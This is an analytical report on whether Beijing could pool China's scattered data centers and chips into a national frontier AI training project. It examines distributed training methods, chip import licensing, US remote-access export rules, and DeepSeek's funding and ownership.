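Skeptics can cite the idle data centers as a reason to doubt that Beijing could run a national AI project. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告(2025年)* (2025) reports that official statistics couldn't keep up with new capacity, which left the government without a clear count of the country's compute. Companies that couldn't find capacity to rent often built their own. Four months later, CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告(2025年)* (2026) still described computing resources as hard to find, schedule and use well.

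Much of the waste came from local officials doing what Beijing rewarded. Beijing asked for self-reliance in computing and got hundreds of data centers within a few years. It can evidently mobilize local governments quickly but has more trouble making them selective. A single national project would need only a few sites, which a ministry could supervise directly, so the failure to restrain hundreds of localities is weak evidence that Beijing couldn't run one. It is stronger evidence that Beijing would struggle to ration compute nationwide, which would depend on far more local cooperation.

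The opposite inference is that waste gives Beijing a reason to take control. The timing fits, since the NDRC's assessment and the MIIT's plan to sell spare capacity both followed the glut. These measures strengthen central authority over where data centers go and how owners sell their capacity. But part of Beijing's motive is financial. Local state investment companies, many already deep in debt, paid for much of the building, and Beijing would worry about their losses even if China could import every chip it wanted.

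The remedies also favor several large companies over one national organization. Moving customers to public clouds brings business to Alibaba and Huawei, and 心智观察所 expects the state carriers and leading cloud companies to absorb the better local centers. There is too little idle compute to build a frontier project. To build one in late 2026, Beijing would have to take chips that companies are already using, or claim new ones before those companies could buy them.

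## Whether scattered data centers can train one frontier model

Chips that Beijing took from their owners would still be spread across dozens of cities. This would hardly matter if they ran separate jobs, but chips training one model normally can't start the next step until they have exchanged results from the previous one.

According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, large-scale training normally relies on a very fast network, identical chips, and a stable set of machines owned by one operator. A pool of China's existing data centers would have none of these.

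### How developers split a training job

In each training step, the chips read a batch of text, calculate how to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions, and make those changes. The text passes through the model's layers in sequence. Developers usually divide this work in several ways at once, and some ways need much faster links between chips than others. The comparison below draws on *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (2025), a white paper on training across distant data centers, published by Purple Mountain Laboratories, a research institute in Nanjing.

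| Method | What each group of chips does | What it sends | Links it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Part of the arithmetic inside every layer | Partial results, several times per layer | Response within microseconds, usually inside one server |
| Expert parallelism | Runs some of the model's specialized parts, or "experts" | Intermediate results, to and from the right experts | Very fast links inside one data center |
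| Data parallelism | Runs a full copy of the model on its own share of the batch | Changes to all the parameters, once per step | Hundreds of gigabits a second for about 1,000 chips |
| Pipeline parallelism | Runs a block of consecutive layers | Results at the boundary between blocks | Tens of gigabits a second per pipeline |

Tensor and expert parallelism have to stay inside a data center. Pipeline parallelism can span cities, with one site running the first half of the layers and another the second half. To keep both sites busy, developers split each batch into small pieces, so the second site works on one piece while the first starts the next. Larger models suit this method better because doubling a model's width roughly quadruples the computation but only doubles the data sent between sites, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

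Data parallelism is the simplest choice for distant sites, and large companies already use it. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The difficulty is the amount of data the sites have to exchange.

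### Two sites and one cable

Suppose two sites use data parallelism to train a model with a trillion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, the updates from each step come to 2 terabytes. A 400-gigabit link like those planned between the hubs carries 50 gigabytes a second, so each exchange takes 40 seconds. If calculating a step takes 10 seconds and the chips wait for every exchange, they work for 10 seconds out of every 50.

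| How the sites exchange updates | Time per exchange | Average per step | Share of time the chips wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 40 s | 40 s | 80% |
| Every step, with updates compressed to a quarter of the size | 10 s | 10 s | 50% |
| Every 100 steps | 40 s | 0.4 s | 4% |
| Every 100 steps, compressed | 10 s | 0.1 s | 1% |
| Every step, over 80 such links | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 5% |

Distance adds almost nothing to these times. A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 millionths of a second per kilometer, so 2,000 kilometers add a hundredth of a second to a 40-second exchange.

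Distance matters more when chips have to exchange results often. With tensor parallelism, they might need four exchanges per layer. In a 70-layer model, a delay of a hundredth of a second per exchange adds up to 2.8 seconds for every small piece of a batch, and a training step can have dozens of pieces.

A rich enough owner can buy the bandwidth. The 80 links in the last row together carry 32,000 gigabits a second, which a single pair of optical fibers can handle with the equipment Epoch AI describes. Epoch AI also worked out a much larger American example, with 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber, 10 gigawatts of power and a model of 72 trillion parameters. The sites would exchange updates after every step and still lose at most 5% of their time. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

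A state carrier that owned a few huge sites could lay dedicated cables between them in the same way. Running dozens of fibers to every 1,000-chip center in the country would make much less sense. Scattered small centers have to use their existing links, which means exchanging updates less often.

### Training with fewer exchanges

The best-known way to train one model across scattered data centers is DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind. Each site trains a copy of the same model on its own data for many steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies and apply the result everywhere. If a parameter starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 at one of two sites and 0.80 at the other, the average change is −0.15, which would take it to 0.85. DiLoCo also carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds, which works better than plain averaging.

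The drawback is that the models drift apart between exchanges, and averaging two models that have learned different things is not the same as training one model on all the data. Early experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. A later version sends the model in fragments while the chips keep working. In the example with two sites, this would mean sending a hundredth of the model, or 20 gigabytes, during each 10-second step, which would take 0.4 seconds.

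*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which groups of chips no longer have to keep pace with one another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and leaves out any group that has broken down. This is useful because breakdowns are routine in large clusters. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In a simulation of such a cluster, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% when the chips were split into eight separate groups.

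The most relevant work for a Chinese pool is *Di-PS* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. The paper describes training a 100-billion-parameter model for 33 days on up to nine clusters with different hardware, which had about 10,100 AI chips in total at their peak. Each cluster trained alone for about two hours at a time, then sent its parameters over links of 10 to 25 gigabits a second to 16 ordinary servers, which merged them. The exchange took about seven minutes for the slowest clusters, and the method added about 6% to the total training time. One newly built cluster failed 31 times during the run, and the others kept training without it.

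| Test | Model and sites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 5 billion parameters, eight groups of chips | Average of 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with ordinary training; 58.8 against 58.7 on image tests |
| Douillard and colleagues' method, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) | 12 billion parameters, four US regions, links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second | Quality matched a single data center, with 236 times less bandwidth |
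| Li and colleagues, controlled test | 14 billion parameters, 16 emulated clusters | 76.1 against 77.1 on a knowledge test, 68.2 against 70.3 on reading, 72.6 against 69.4 on reasoning |
| Li and colleagues, production run | 100 billion parameters, up to nine clusters | About 6% more time, with no single-cluster version of the model for comparison |

These results are good, but they may not show a real loss. Epoch AI cites an earlier study of DiLoCo in which training across eight sites instead of one did as much harm as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. A loss of that size might change average test scores by only about a point, which is hard to distinguish from noise, but it would matter to a country trying to pool its compute. On the illustrative numbers used earlier, full pooling would give a national project about 3.4 times the compute of China's leading lab, and the penalty would reduce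 that to about 2.3 times. Douillard and colleagues find that the gap narrows as models grow, so the penalty could be smaller at the frontier.

But nobody has shown this at frontier scale. Li and colleagues' run used about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token of training data. xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known in 2025, used about 360 times as many, by Epoch AI's estimate. The nine Chinese clusters had roughly the computing power of 3,300 H100s at their peak, because most of their chips were much weaker than an H100. The clusters were also dedicated to the run throughout, which an exchange can't guarantee if owners are free to withdraw their chips.

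### The 2,000-kilometer pool

Liu Yunjie, who leads China's Future Network Test Facility, said that compute pooled over 2,000 kilometers could reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data center of the same size, according to Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025). The facility is a research network that covers 40 cities and has more than 55,000 kilometers of fiber. It went into official operation on December 3, 2025.

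The figure almost certainly comes from a small test in the white paper that Purple Mountain Laboratories published that August, so it probably doesn't show that China has already joined up its scattered data centers with almost no loss of efficiency. The test used 24 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which fit in three servers. The engineers first trained a 101-billion-parameter model with all 24 chips in one cluster. They then split the chips between two clusters, labeled Qingyang and Hangzhou and connected by more than 2,000 kilometers of fiber, and measured how much text each chip processed per second.

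| Test with 24 H20 chips | Time per step | Speed compared with one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 60.7 s | 100% |
| Two clusters | 68.4 s | 88.75% |
| Two clusters, sending data while calculating | 64.4 s | 94.26% |
| One cluster, with batches about four times as large | 210.4 s | 100% |
| Two clusters, with batches about four times as large | 214.8 s | 97.95% |

The 98% figure compares speed for 24 chips with large batches and doesn't measure how much of China's compute a pool could use. Splitting the work probably didn't make the model worse, since the test used pipeline parallelism, which performs the same calculation as a single cluster would. But developers can't keep enlarging batches to improve the ratio, because beyond a certain size the model learns very little more from a larger batch.

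The choice of chip also raised the measured efficiency, because H20s calculate slowly and communication therefore takes up a smaller share of the total time. An H200 has over six times the processing power, so the 60.7 seconds of work would take about 10. If the split still added 7.7 seconds, efficiency would drop from 89% to 57%. Sending data during the calculation would recover some of this loss.

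Scaling from 24 chips to 100,000 is harder and would take about 4,000 such pipelines running in parallel. If each needed 10 gigabits a second, the low end of the white paper's range, the total would be 40,000 gigabits a second, or a hundred 400-gigabit links. Dedicated fiber between two large sites could carry that much, as in Epoch AI's design, but the test didn't cover this.

The tests do show the value of reserved network capacity. When the engineers added competing traffic to an ordinary connection, the time per step rose from 68.4 to 171.1 seconds. With reserved capacity, it rose only to 70.2 seconds. The facility's opening demonstration, which moved data from a large radio telescope, gave a similar result. Competing traffic cut the speed of an ordinary connection from about 42 gigabits a second to less than 1, while the reserved channel kept its full 50 gigabits a second.

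Purple Mountain Laboratories doesn't recommend the system for training frontier models. According to the white paper, only a handful of developers train such models, and they want identical chips in one building and would rather move servers than train across provinces. The system is intended for companies that want to adapt an open model with a few dozen chips for a few days and don't care where the chips are. The national computing network already offers something close to this.

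Chinese engineers are interested in long-distance training partly because of the American controls. In *广域长距离高性能传输技术研究与讨论*, 梁腾, 杨健 and colleagues (2024) give the ban on advanced chips and the scattering of clusters around the country as two of their reasons for studying it. They tested data transfer over 2,100 kilometers between Shenzhen and Zhongwei. Researchers at Huawei and China Telecom, a state carrier, wrote *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, a sign that the carrier is interested too.

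### When the chips don't match

A Chinese pool would also have to combine several generations of Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascends and chips from smaller Chinese companies. If all of them have to finish a step together, the faster chips must wait for the slowest. For example, a group of H100s might be paired with an equally large group of Ascend 910Cs that work at 60% of the speed. If each group gets half of the batch, the H100s sit idle 40% of the time, and the two groups together do the work of 1.2 groups of H100s. Giving the H100s 62.5% of the batch raises this to the full 1.6.

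Dividing the work in proportion to speed is harder when the speeds are unknown or unsteady, as they often are. Douillard and colleagues tested this on two generations of Google's chips, where the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and added some random variation. When every group waited for all the others, the system did useful work 84% of the time. When no group waited, this rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short waiting period, long enough for most of the updates to arrive, kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back to 37.0.

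Li and colleagues found much the same with more varied hardware. In their tests, letting each cluster update the model whenever it was ready stopped the model from learning properly. When the system waited for every cluster, adding slower ones after the twelfth made the whole system slower. Their solution combines a short wait with a filter that rejects unusual updates. It worked even with large differences in speed, but when some clusters were more than a hundred times slower than others, the system discarded many of the slower clusters' updates. A pool might therefore work better without its weakest data centers.

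Speed is only part of the problem. *H2*, a paper on training with more than 1,000 chips of different makes, also cites differences in the chips' software, in how they carry out basic operations, and in the programs they use to communicate. The chips also differ in memory, so a model layer that fits on one may not fit on another. Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. A team that combines chips of three makes has to deal with three sets of bugs and may struggle to tell which chip caused an error.

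DiLoCo avoids some of this because each site can use a single make of chip and exchange only parameters. Purple Mountain Laboratories tried closer mixing by adding four Chinese BI150 cards to the 24 H20s. Speed per card was 95% of the single-cluster result. This is encouraging, but four cards are too few to expose most of the problems of a large mixed cluster.

### One large site

New chips can be installed together at one site. American companies consider splitting training between sites mainly because they struggle to get enough power at one. China can supply power more easily, so it has less reason to split training. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer a single campus where they can get one, since it has fewer points of failure and can run training methods that need heavy communication between chips.

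Chinese manufacturers are building "supernodes", groups of chips linked so fast that they work almost like one machine. Li Liu, a vice president at Sugon, says in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) that supernodes are turning from custom equipment into standard units. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, announced in September 2025 for release at the end of 2026, is designed to link 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei plans to combine 64 of these SuperPoDs into a SuperCluster of more than 500,000 chips. Liao argues in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet* that the company's strategy depends more on the links between chips than on any single chip.

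Better links help weak chips work together, but they don't make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's projections for Huawei's Horinger site imply a 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100. A SuperPoD would then match about 4,000 H100s, and a full SuperCluster about 250,000, somewhat less than the largest American site had in June 2025. One SuperCluster would take about a fifth of the AI chips SMIC's most advanced line could make in 2026, by one Chinese estimate.

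Epoch AI estimates that China's Horinger site grew from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, and expects it to reach 104,000 by late December. If Huawei used the August capacity for one 100-day training run, with the chips at 30% of their maximum 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations. That is about 150 times as many as in Li and colleagues' nine-cluster run, and 40% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A single Chinese site could therefore train a much larger model than any that Chinese researchers are known to have trained across scattered sites.

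However, Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, so China would need about 14 Horingers to match it even if they worked together perfectly. It would need about 27 if the penalty from the earlier DiLoCo study kept growing at the same rate as sites were added. Those 27 would equal 2.2 million H100s, more than four fifths of all the AI compute in China in September 2026. This is a rough extrapolation, and dedicated cables would avoid much of the penalty. But even with no penalty, China would have to put over 40% of its compute into one training run to match a single American company's site.

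### What pooling could deliver

The promising way to pool data centers for frontier training is to link a few sites like Horinger with dedicated fiber. Three such sites could probably do at least twice the work of one, even with the DiLoCo penalty. Including hundreds of small local centers would add very little compute, and it would mean more breakdowns and more kinds of chips. The idle capacity Beijing could recover in clusters of 10,000 chips or more is probably equivalent to 6,000 to 19,000 H100s. That might be enough to repeat Li and colleagues' run, which produced a respectable model, but it wouldn't be enough to train a leading one.

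Scattered sites could contribute more to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which separate machines can do without exchanging data. One large site could update a trillion-parameter model and send out new copies, each taking 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would come back in about a second, because text files are small. The attempts can come from a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, has trained a model this way with more than 800 machines, using four times as much compute to generate attempts as to update the model.

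As developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, scattered chips become more useful to a frontier lab. This is probably the best technical argument for pooling China's compute. The machines still need enough memory to run the model at a reasonable speed, which rules out some of the weakest centers.

Inference is even easier than training to spread across data centers. At 1 byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1 terabyte, which fits in the memory of two servers with eight H20s each. A small data center can run several copies and serve customers without a fast link to another city. A national project could therefore leave inference to small data centers and keep its best cluster free for training.

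Small clusters also suit experiments, because researchers test many ideas on small models before a large run, and each test can run separately. Li and colleagues cite a study in which more than 98% of language-model jobs needed fewer than 100 chips, most of them for evaluation, debugging or further training of existing models. A lab with access to a hundred scattered clusters could run many experiments at once and would need the large site only for the ideas that worked.

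## Who controls the scarce chips and the leading labs

A national lab couldn't train a leading model without chips that companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance now hold, and it could use a hundred scattered clusters only with their owners' permission. Beijing has considerable influence over which chips these companies buy, but much less over what they train on them.

### Licenses for Nvidia's H200

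Beijing's own import block kept H200 chips out of Chinese data centers after Washington decided in January 2026 to review exports case by case. In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why. 권 (2026) reports in *중, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* that officials would approve each company separately, and only for training. Companies would have to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

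Chinese officials were considering allowing a total of under 200,000 H200 chips, less than half of what companies had asked for, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates at the same speed, so 200,000 of them would have added just under 8% to China's AI compute in September.

These licenses are a form of allocation, the third of the four degrees of central control, but they cover only one imported chip. The training-only condition comes closest to a national project because it reserves the best legal chips for building models. But officials offered the chips to several competing developers. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

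Far fewer chips arrived than officials had discussed. *China Reportedly Allows ByteDance And Tencent To Import 10,000 H200 Chips* (Moon, 2026) reports that the two companies had received 10,000 each by mid-August. Those 20,000 H200s equaled less than five days of growth in China's compute. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. They were to go to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. A government in a hurry to build a frontier cluster would hardly leave its best legal chips there, so protecting Chinese chipmakers seems to have mattered more.

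The technology ministry used the same procedure in September for the RTX Pro 5500, a new Nvidia workstation card. It asked companies how many they planned to buy and for what purpose, and told some that it intended to approve the purchases, according to *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). But Beijing can ration only the chips that Washington and Nvidia let through. In November Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200 (Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026), so permission to import one is of very little use.

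### Who gets Chinese chips

Beijing has more lasting power over chips made in China. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had required new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case.

This guidance steers money away from Nvidia but doesn't favor any one Chinese supplier, such as Huawei or Cambricon, or any one of the labs that rent the finished data centers. It also makes the state's own data centers less useful for a national project, because if state-funded sites can't install Nvidia chips, the best chips in the country end up with private companies.

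The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that the shortage had led officials to intervene in how SMIC allocates its production, with Huawei getting priority. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than a published rule. If the report is right, the state is favoring one chip designer over others, but not necessarily one AI lab, because Huawei sells many of its chips to other companies, including ByteDance and Tencent. The pressure to ration may have eased a little, since Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* describes a rise in SMIC's chip supplies in 2026.

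| State decision | What officials choose | Does it direct chips to one user? |
|---|---|---|
| H200 import licenses | The buyers, the number of chips and their purpose | No. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have all received permission or chips |
| Chinese chips only in state-funded data centers | The chips' country of origin | No |
| Reported intervention at SMIC | Whose chip designs SMIC makes first | Partly. Huawei benefits most but supplies many others |

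### Who pays for the data centers

Company spending is much larger than the state plan that Bloomberg reported in June. The plan totals 2 trillion yuan over five years, an average of 400 billion a year. Rhodium expects its 13 companies to spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026 and more than 1.2 trillion in 2027, which together would exceed the plan's five-year total.

The 13 companies include three state-owned carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, so this is not quite a comparison of state and private money. The carriers would run most of the new data centers under the plan, so some of the same spending could appear in both totals. The plan would account for 43% of the spending if all 400 billion yuan were part of the 932 billion, and 30% of the combined total if none of it were. Rhodium also defines its sample loosely. It describes all 13 companies as listed,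 though Huawei isn't, and names ByteDance as the largest contributor to this year's growth, though ByteDance is not one of the 13.

Private spending is large even without the carriers. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu made 208 billion yuan of capital investments in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the state plan would spend in an average six months, though not all of it went to AI. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, Alibaba's investments rose from 86 billion yuan to 126 billion in the fiscal year that ended in March and went mainly to cloud computing and data centers.

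The state may gain influence as these companies run short of cash. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the cash their businesses bring in minus what they invest) fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American cloud companies have covered a similar shortage by selling bonds, but Chinese AI companies depend mostly on share sales and bank loans. The state owns China's largest banks, and a company that needs a loan to build a data center can't ignore its bank's preferences as easily as one that pays out of profits.

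The largest known Chinese clusters belong to companies. Huawei, which says its employees own it, has the Horinger site. DeepSeek and Zhipu are building their own gigawatt-scale data centers, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). State carriers might own more of the capacity in a few years, but for now a national project would first need Huawei's cooperation.

Huawei might be fairly willing to join a state project, since it depends on SMIC for its chips and on Beijing for protection from Nvidia's competition. Alibaba and ByteDance would lose more by joining because they have their own products to support. So a state project built around Huawei's hardware is easier to imagine than one that takes over every large cluster.

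### Computing power rented abroad

In mid-2026 Chinese labs still did much of their frontier training on Nvidia chips in other countries. Chan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

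Beijing can't pool the chips that Chinese companies rent from Malaysian data centers, because it can put pressure on the companies but not on the data centers that own the chips.

Washington closed off this compute in two steps. The first, in May 2026, concerned chips that Chinese companies buy for their own sites abroad. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad. The requirement dates from November 2023, but the status of those subsidiaries had been unclear since May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a broader Biden-era rule. The guidance didn't require data centers to switch off chips they already had.

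The second step, the rule of November 2026, covers renting. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Morrison Foerster explains how its license requirement works:

1. A data center provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies, and its suppliers need a license, above 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.
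2. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among linked sites.
3. The license requirement also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.
4. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions."

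Chinese companies can therefore still rent a few hundred chips for an experiment or a small service, but not the tens of thousands they need for a frontier model. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers. Overseas operators that serve Chinese customers must identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule comes amid an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers and that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

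The rule's effect on existing contracts is less certain. An operator that already has its chips can keep them running without anything from the United States, so the main threat is that it couldn't buy more. Morrison Foerster thinks the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are open to challenge, and the public can comment on the rule until January 19. But few large operators would want to give up Nvidia's next generation of chips to keep a Chinese customer.

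Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of the company's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could disrupt some data center plans outside China and said it was still assessing the damage. Both companies had reason to prepare investors for bad news, but they had just reported results and had little to gain from exaggerating. Beijing called the rule "economic coercion."

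In July, Graylin and colleagues described the compute shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", because Chinese labs had reorganized their work around it. The labs did this while they could still rent Nvidia chips abroad, and the coming year will show how much of their success depended on those rentals.

### Does the loss give Beijing more power?

Suppose Chinese companies use 150 units of compute, 50 of them abroad. If the American rule takes away all 50, Beijing still has only the 100 units in China to pool. But the companies now depend entirely on those 100, and officials influence much of the supply that could replace the lost 50.

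The rule also removes a reason for Beijing to leave the labs alone, since a merger would no longer mean losing access to foreign chips that only private companies could rent. This is probably the most important way the rule favors centralization, although it only reduces the drawbacks of a national project and doesn't make one more useful.

Companies still have some independence. Alibaba, for example, designs its own chips, so it doesn't have to wait for Huawei to sell it any. In September its chief executive called the new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. Lau expects all Chinese developers to rely on domestic chips in the longer run and says the industry is progressing quickly.

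Chinese chip designers still need a factory, and very few factories can make advanced chips for them. The November rule also gives factories outside China fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. If that pushes more Chinese designs to SMIC, allocating SMIC's output will become the state's strongest means of controlling private AI companies. An official could then favor Huawei over Alibaba, or one lab's supplier over another's, without interfering with existing data centers.

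### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

Outsiders most often expect Beijing to choose DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with his hedge fund's profits and took no outside money until 2026. In April, a funding round of at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation was under discussion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. By June, DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion).

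Observers had expected the state's main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, to lead DeepSeek's funding round. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the founder, Liang, instead put in about 20 billion yuan himself. Tencent invested 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. After the round, DeepSeek was worth about 400 billion yuan, or $59 billion.

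Outside investors got very little control. Their money went into a partnership that Liang manages, so he keeps the votes and they get a share of the profits. They agreed not to sell for five years unless the company goes public sooner. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, they didn't expect board seats.

The one exception was the state's national AI fund, which put 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and is free to sell. At the company's valuation, that buys about 0.25% of the shares, far too few to outvote Liang. A small state holding can still matter if it comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of three board seats. Accounts of the DeepSeek deal mention ordinary voting rights for the fund but no veto. The fund still clearly has a legal position inside the company that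 Tencent lacks, although Tencent invested ten times as much in the round.

A second, larger round followed in October. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported a total of at least $12 billion while the deal was under way. The final total was 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from almost 30 investors, according to figures that The Information obtained and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarized.

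| | June round | October round |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2%, or about 1 billion yuan | 27%, or about 28 billion yuan |
| National AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |

The state's share rose sharply, but the AI fund, the investor with a clear policy role, invested the same amount as before. Most of the new state money came from China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities, and the insurer China Life, which each invested 2 billion to 8 billion yuan. Investment banks and insurers often buy into a company shortly before it goes public, as DeepSeek plans to do, so some of this money is probably ordinary investment by institutions that happen to be state-owned.

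The investments by the carriers and SMIC are more interesting because China Mobile and China Telecom own data centers and SMIC makes chips. DeepSeek is trying to develop its own chip, and having the country's main chipmaker as a shareholder could help it get production capacity, though SMIC has many other customers with powerful backers. If the October investors accepted the same terms as the June investors, the carriers and SMIC have a financial interest in DeepSeek's success but no vote on its research.

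Liang therefore still seems to control DeepSeek. He has told investors that he puts basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit and that the company will keep releasing open models. These aims may suit Beijing, but he already held them before the state bought a stake.

Chip prices help explain why DeepSeek needed so much money. While it was raising the second round, the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose in China from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partway through, both because of the higher prices and to prepare for a collapse in AI investment. At 19 million yuan a server, the whole 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 44,000 chips, with the computing power of roughly 100,000 H100s. That is about as much as Epoch AI expects at Horinger by late December.

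### One national champion or several?

"National champion" usually means a company that the state chooses and supports ahead of its domestic rivals. Kam (2026), in *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"*, applies the term to Chinese AI start-ups as a group, whose value to the country lies in combining Chinese chips, cloud services and robots. That is a reasonable description of industrial policy, but supporting half a dozen separate companies is not the same as running a single national project.

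DeepSeek does have far more money than the other start-ups:

| Company | Recent fundraising | Value in June 2026 | Yearly revenue from AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About $23 billion in two rounds | $59 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Moonshot | About $7.5 billion in 2026, by August | $30 billion | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong, seeking a second listing | $18 billion | $0.8 billion |
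| Zhipu | 4 billion yuan from its Hong Kong listing, seeking 15 billion more in Shanghai | $95 billion | Not listed separately |

The revenue figures are Rhodium's, taken from TOP创新区研究院's Chinese digest of its report, and annualize current sales. The digest also gives a more recent valuation of $50 billion for Moonshot. DeepSeek has raised about three times as much as Moonshot while earning half as much, which suggests that investors are paying for something other than its sales. Political favor could be part of it, but state investors supplied only 19% of the money from the two rounds. Without them, DeepSeek would still have raised nearly $19 billion, over twice Moonshot's total.

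DeepSeek looks small next to the big technology companies. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan on capital investments in the three months to September, about as much as DeepSeek raised in its June round. At that pace, Alibaba would spend the equivalent of both DeepSeek rounds in a little over nine months.

DeepSeek has not had priority for chips either. In July, officials told it and other companies that they could buy H200s, but the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent. If the state had already picked DeepSeek to build China's best model, it probably would have sent DeepSeek the first 20,000 H200s. DeepSeek may still receive favors that nobody outside the company knows about, and the case for calling it *the* national champion would be much stronger if the reported gigawatt site at Ulanqab turns out to be real and state-backed. So far, DeepSeek looks like a popular private lab in which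 the state has bought a growing minority stake.

### Keeping labs in Chinese hands

Beijing is stricter about who may buy a Chinese AI company than about which company should lead. Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, at the end of 2025, and China's commerce ministry opened a review of the deal in January 2026. By October, Manus had split from Meta. Peng reports that it then raised more than $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office. The sequence suggests that official pressure contributed to the split, and other founders will probably hesitate to sell to an American company.

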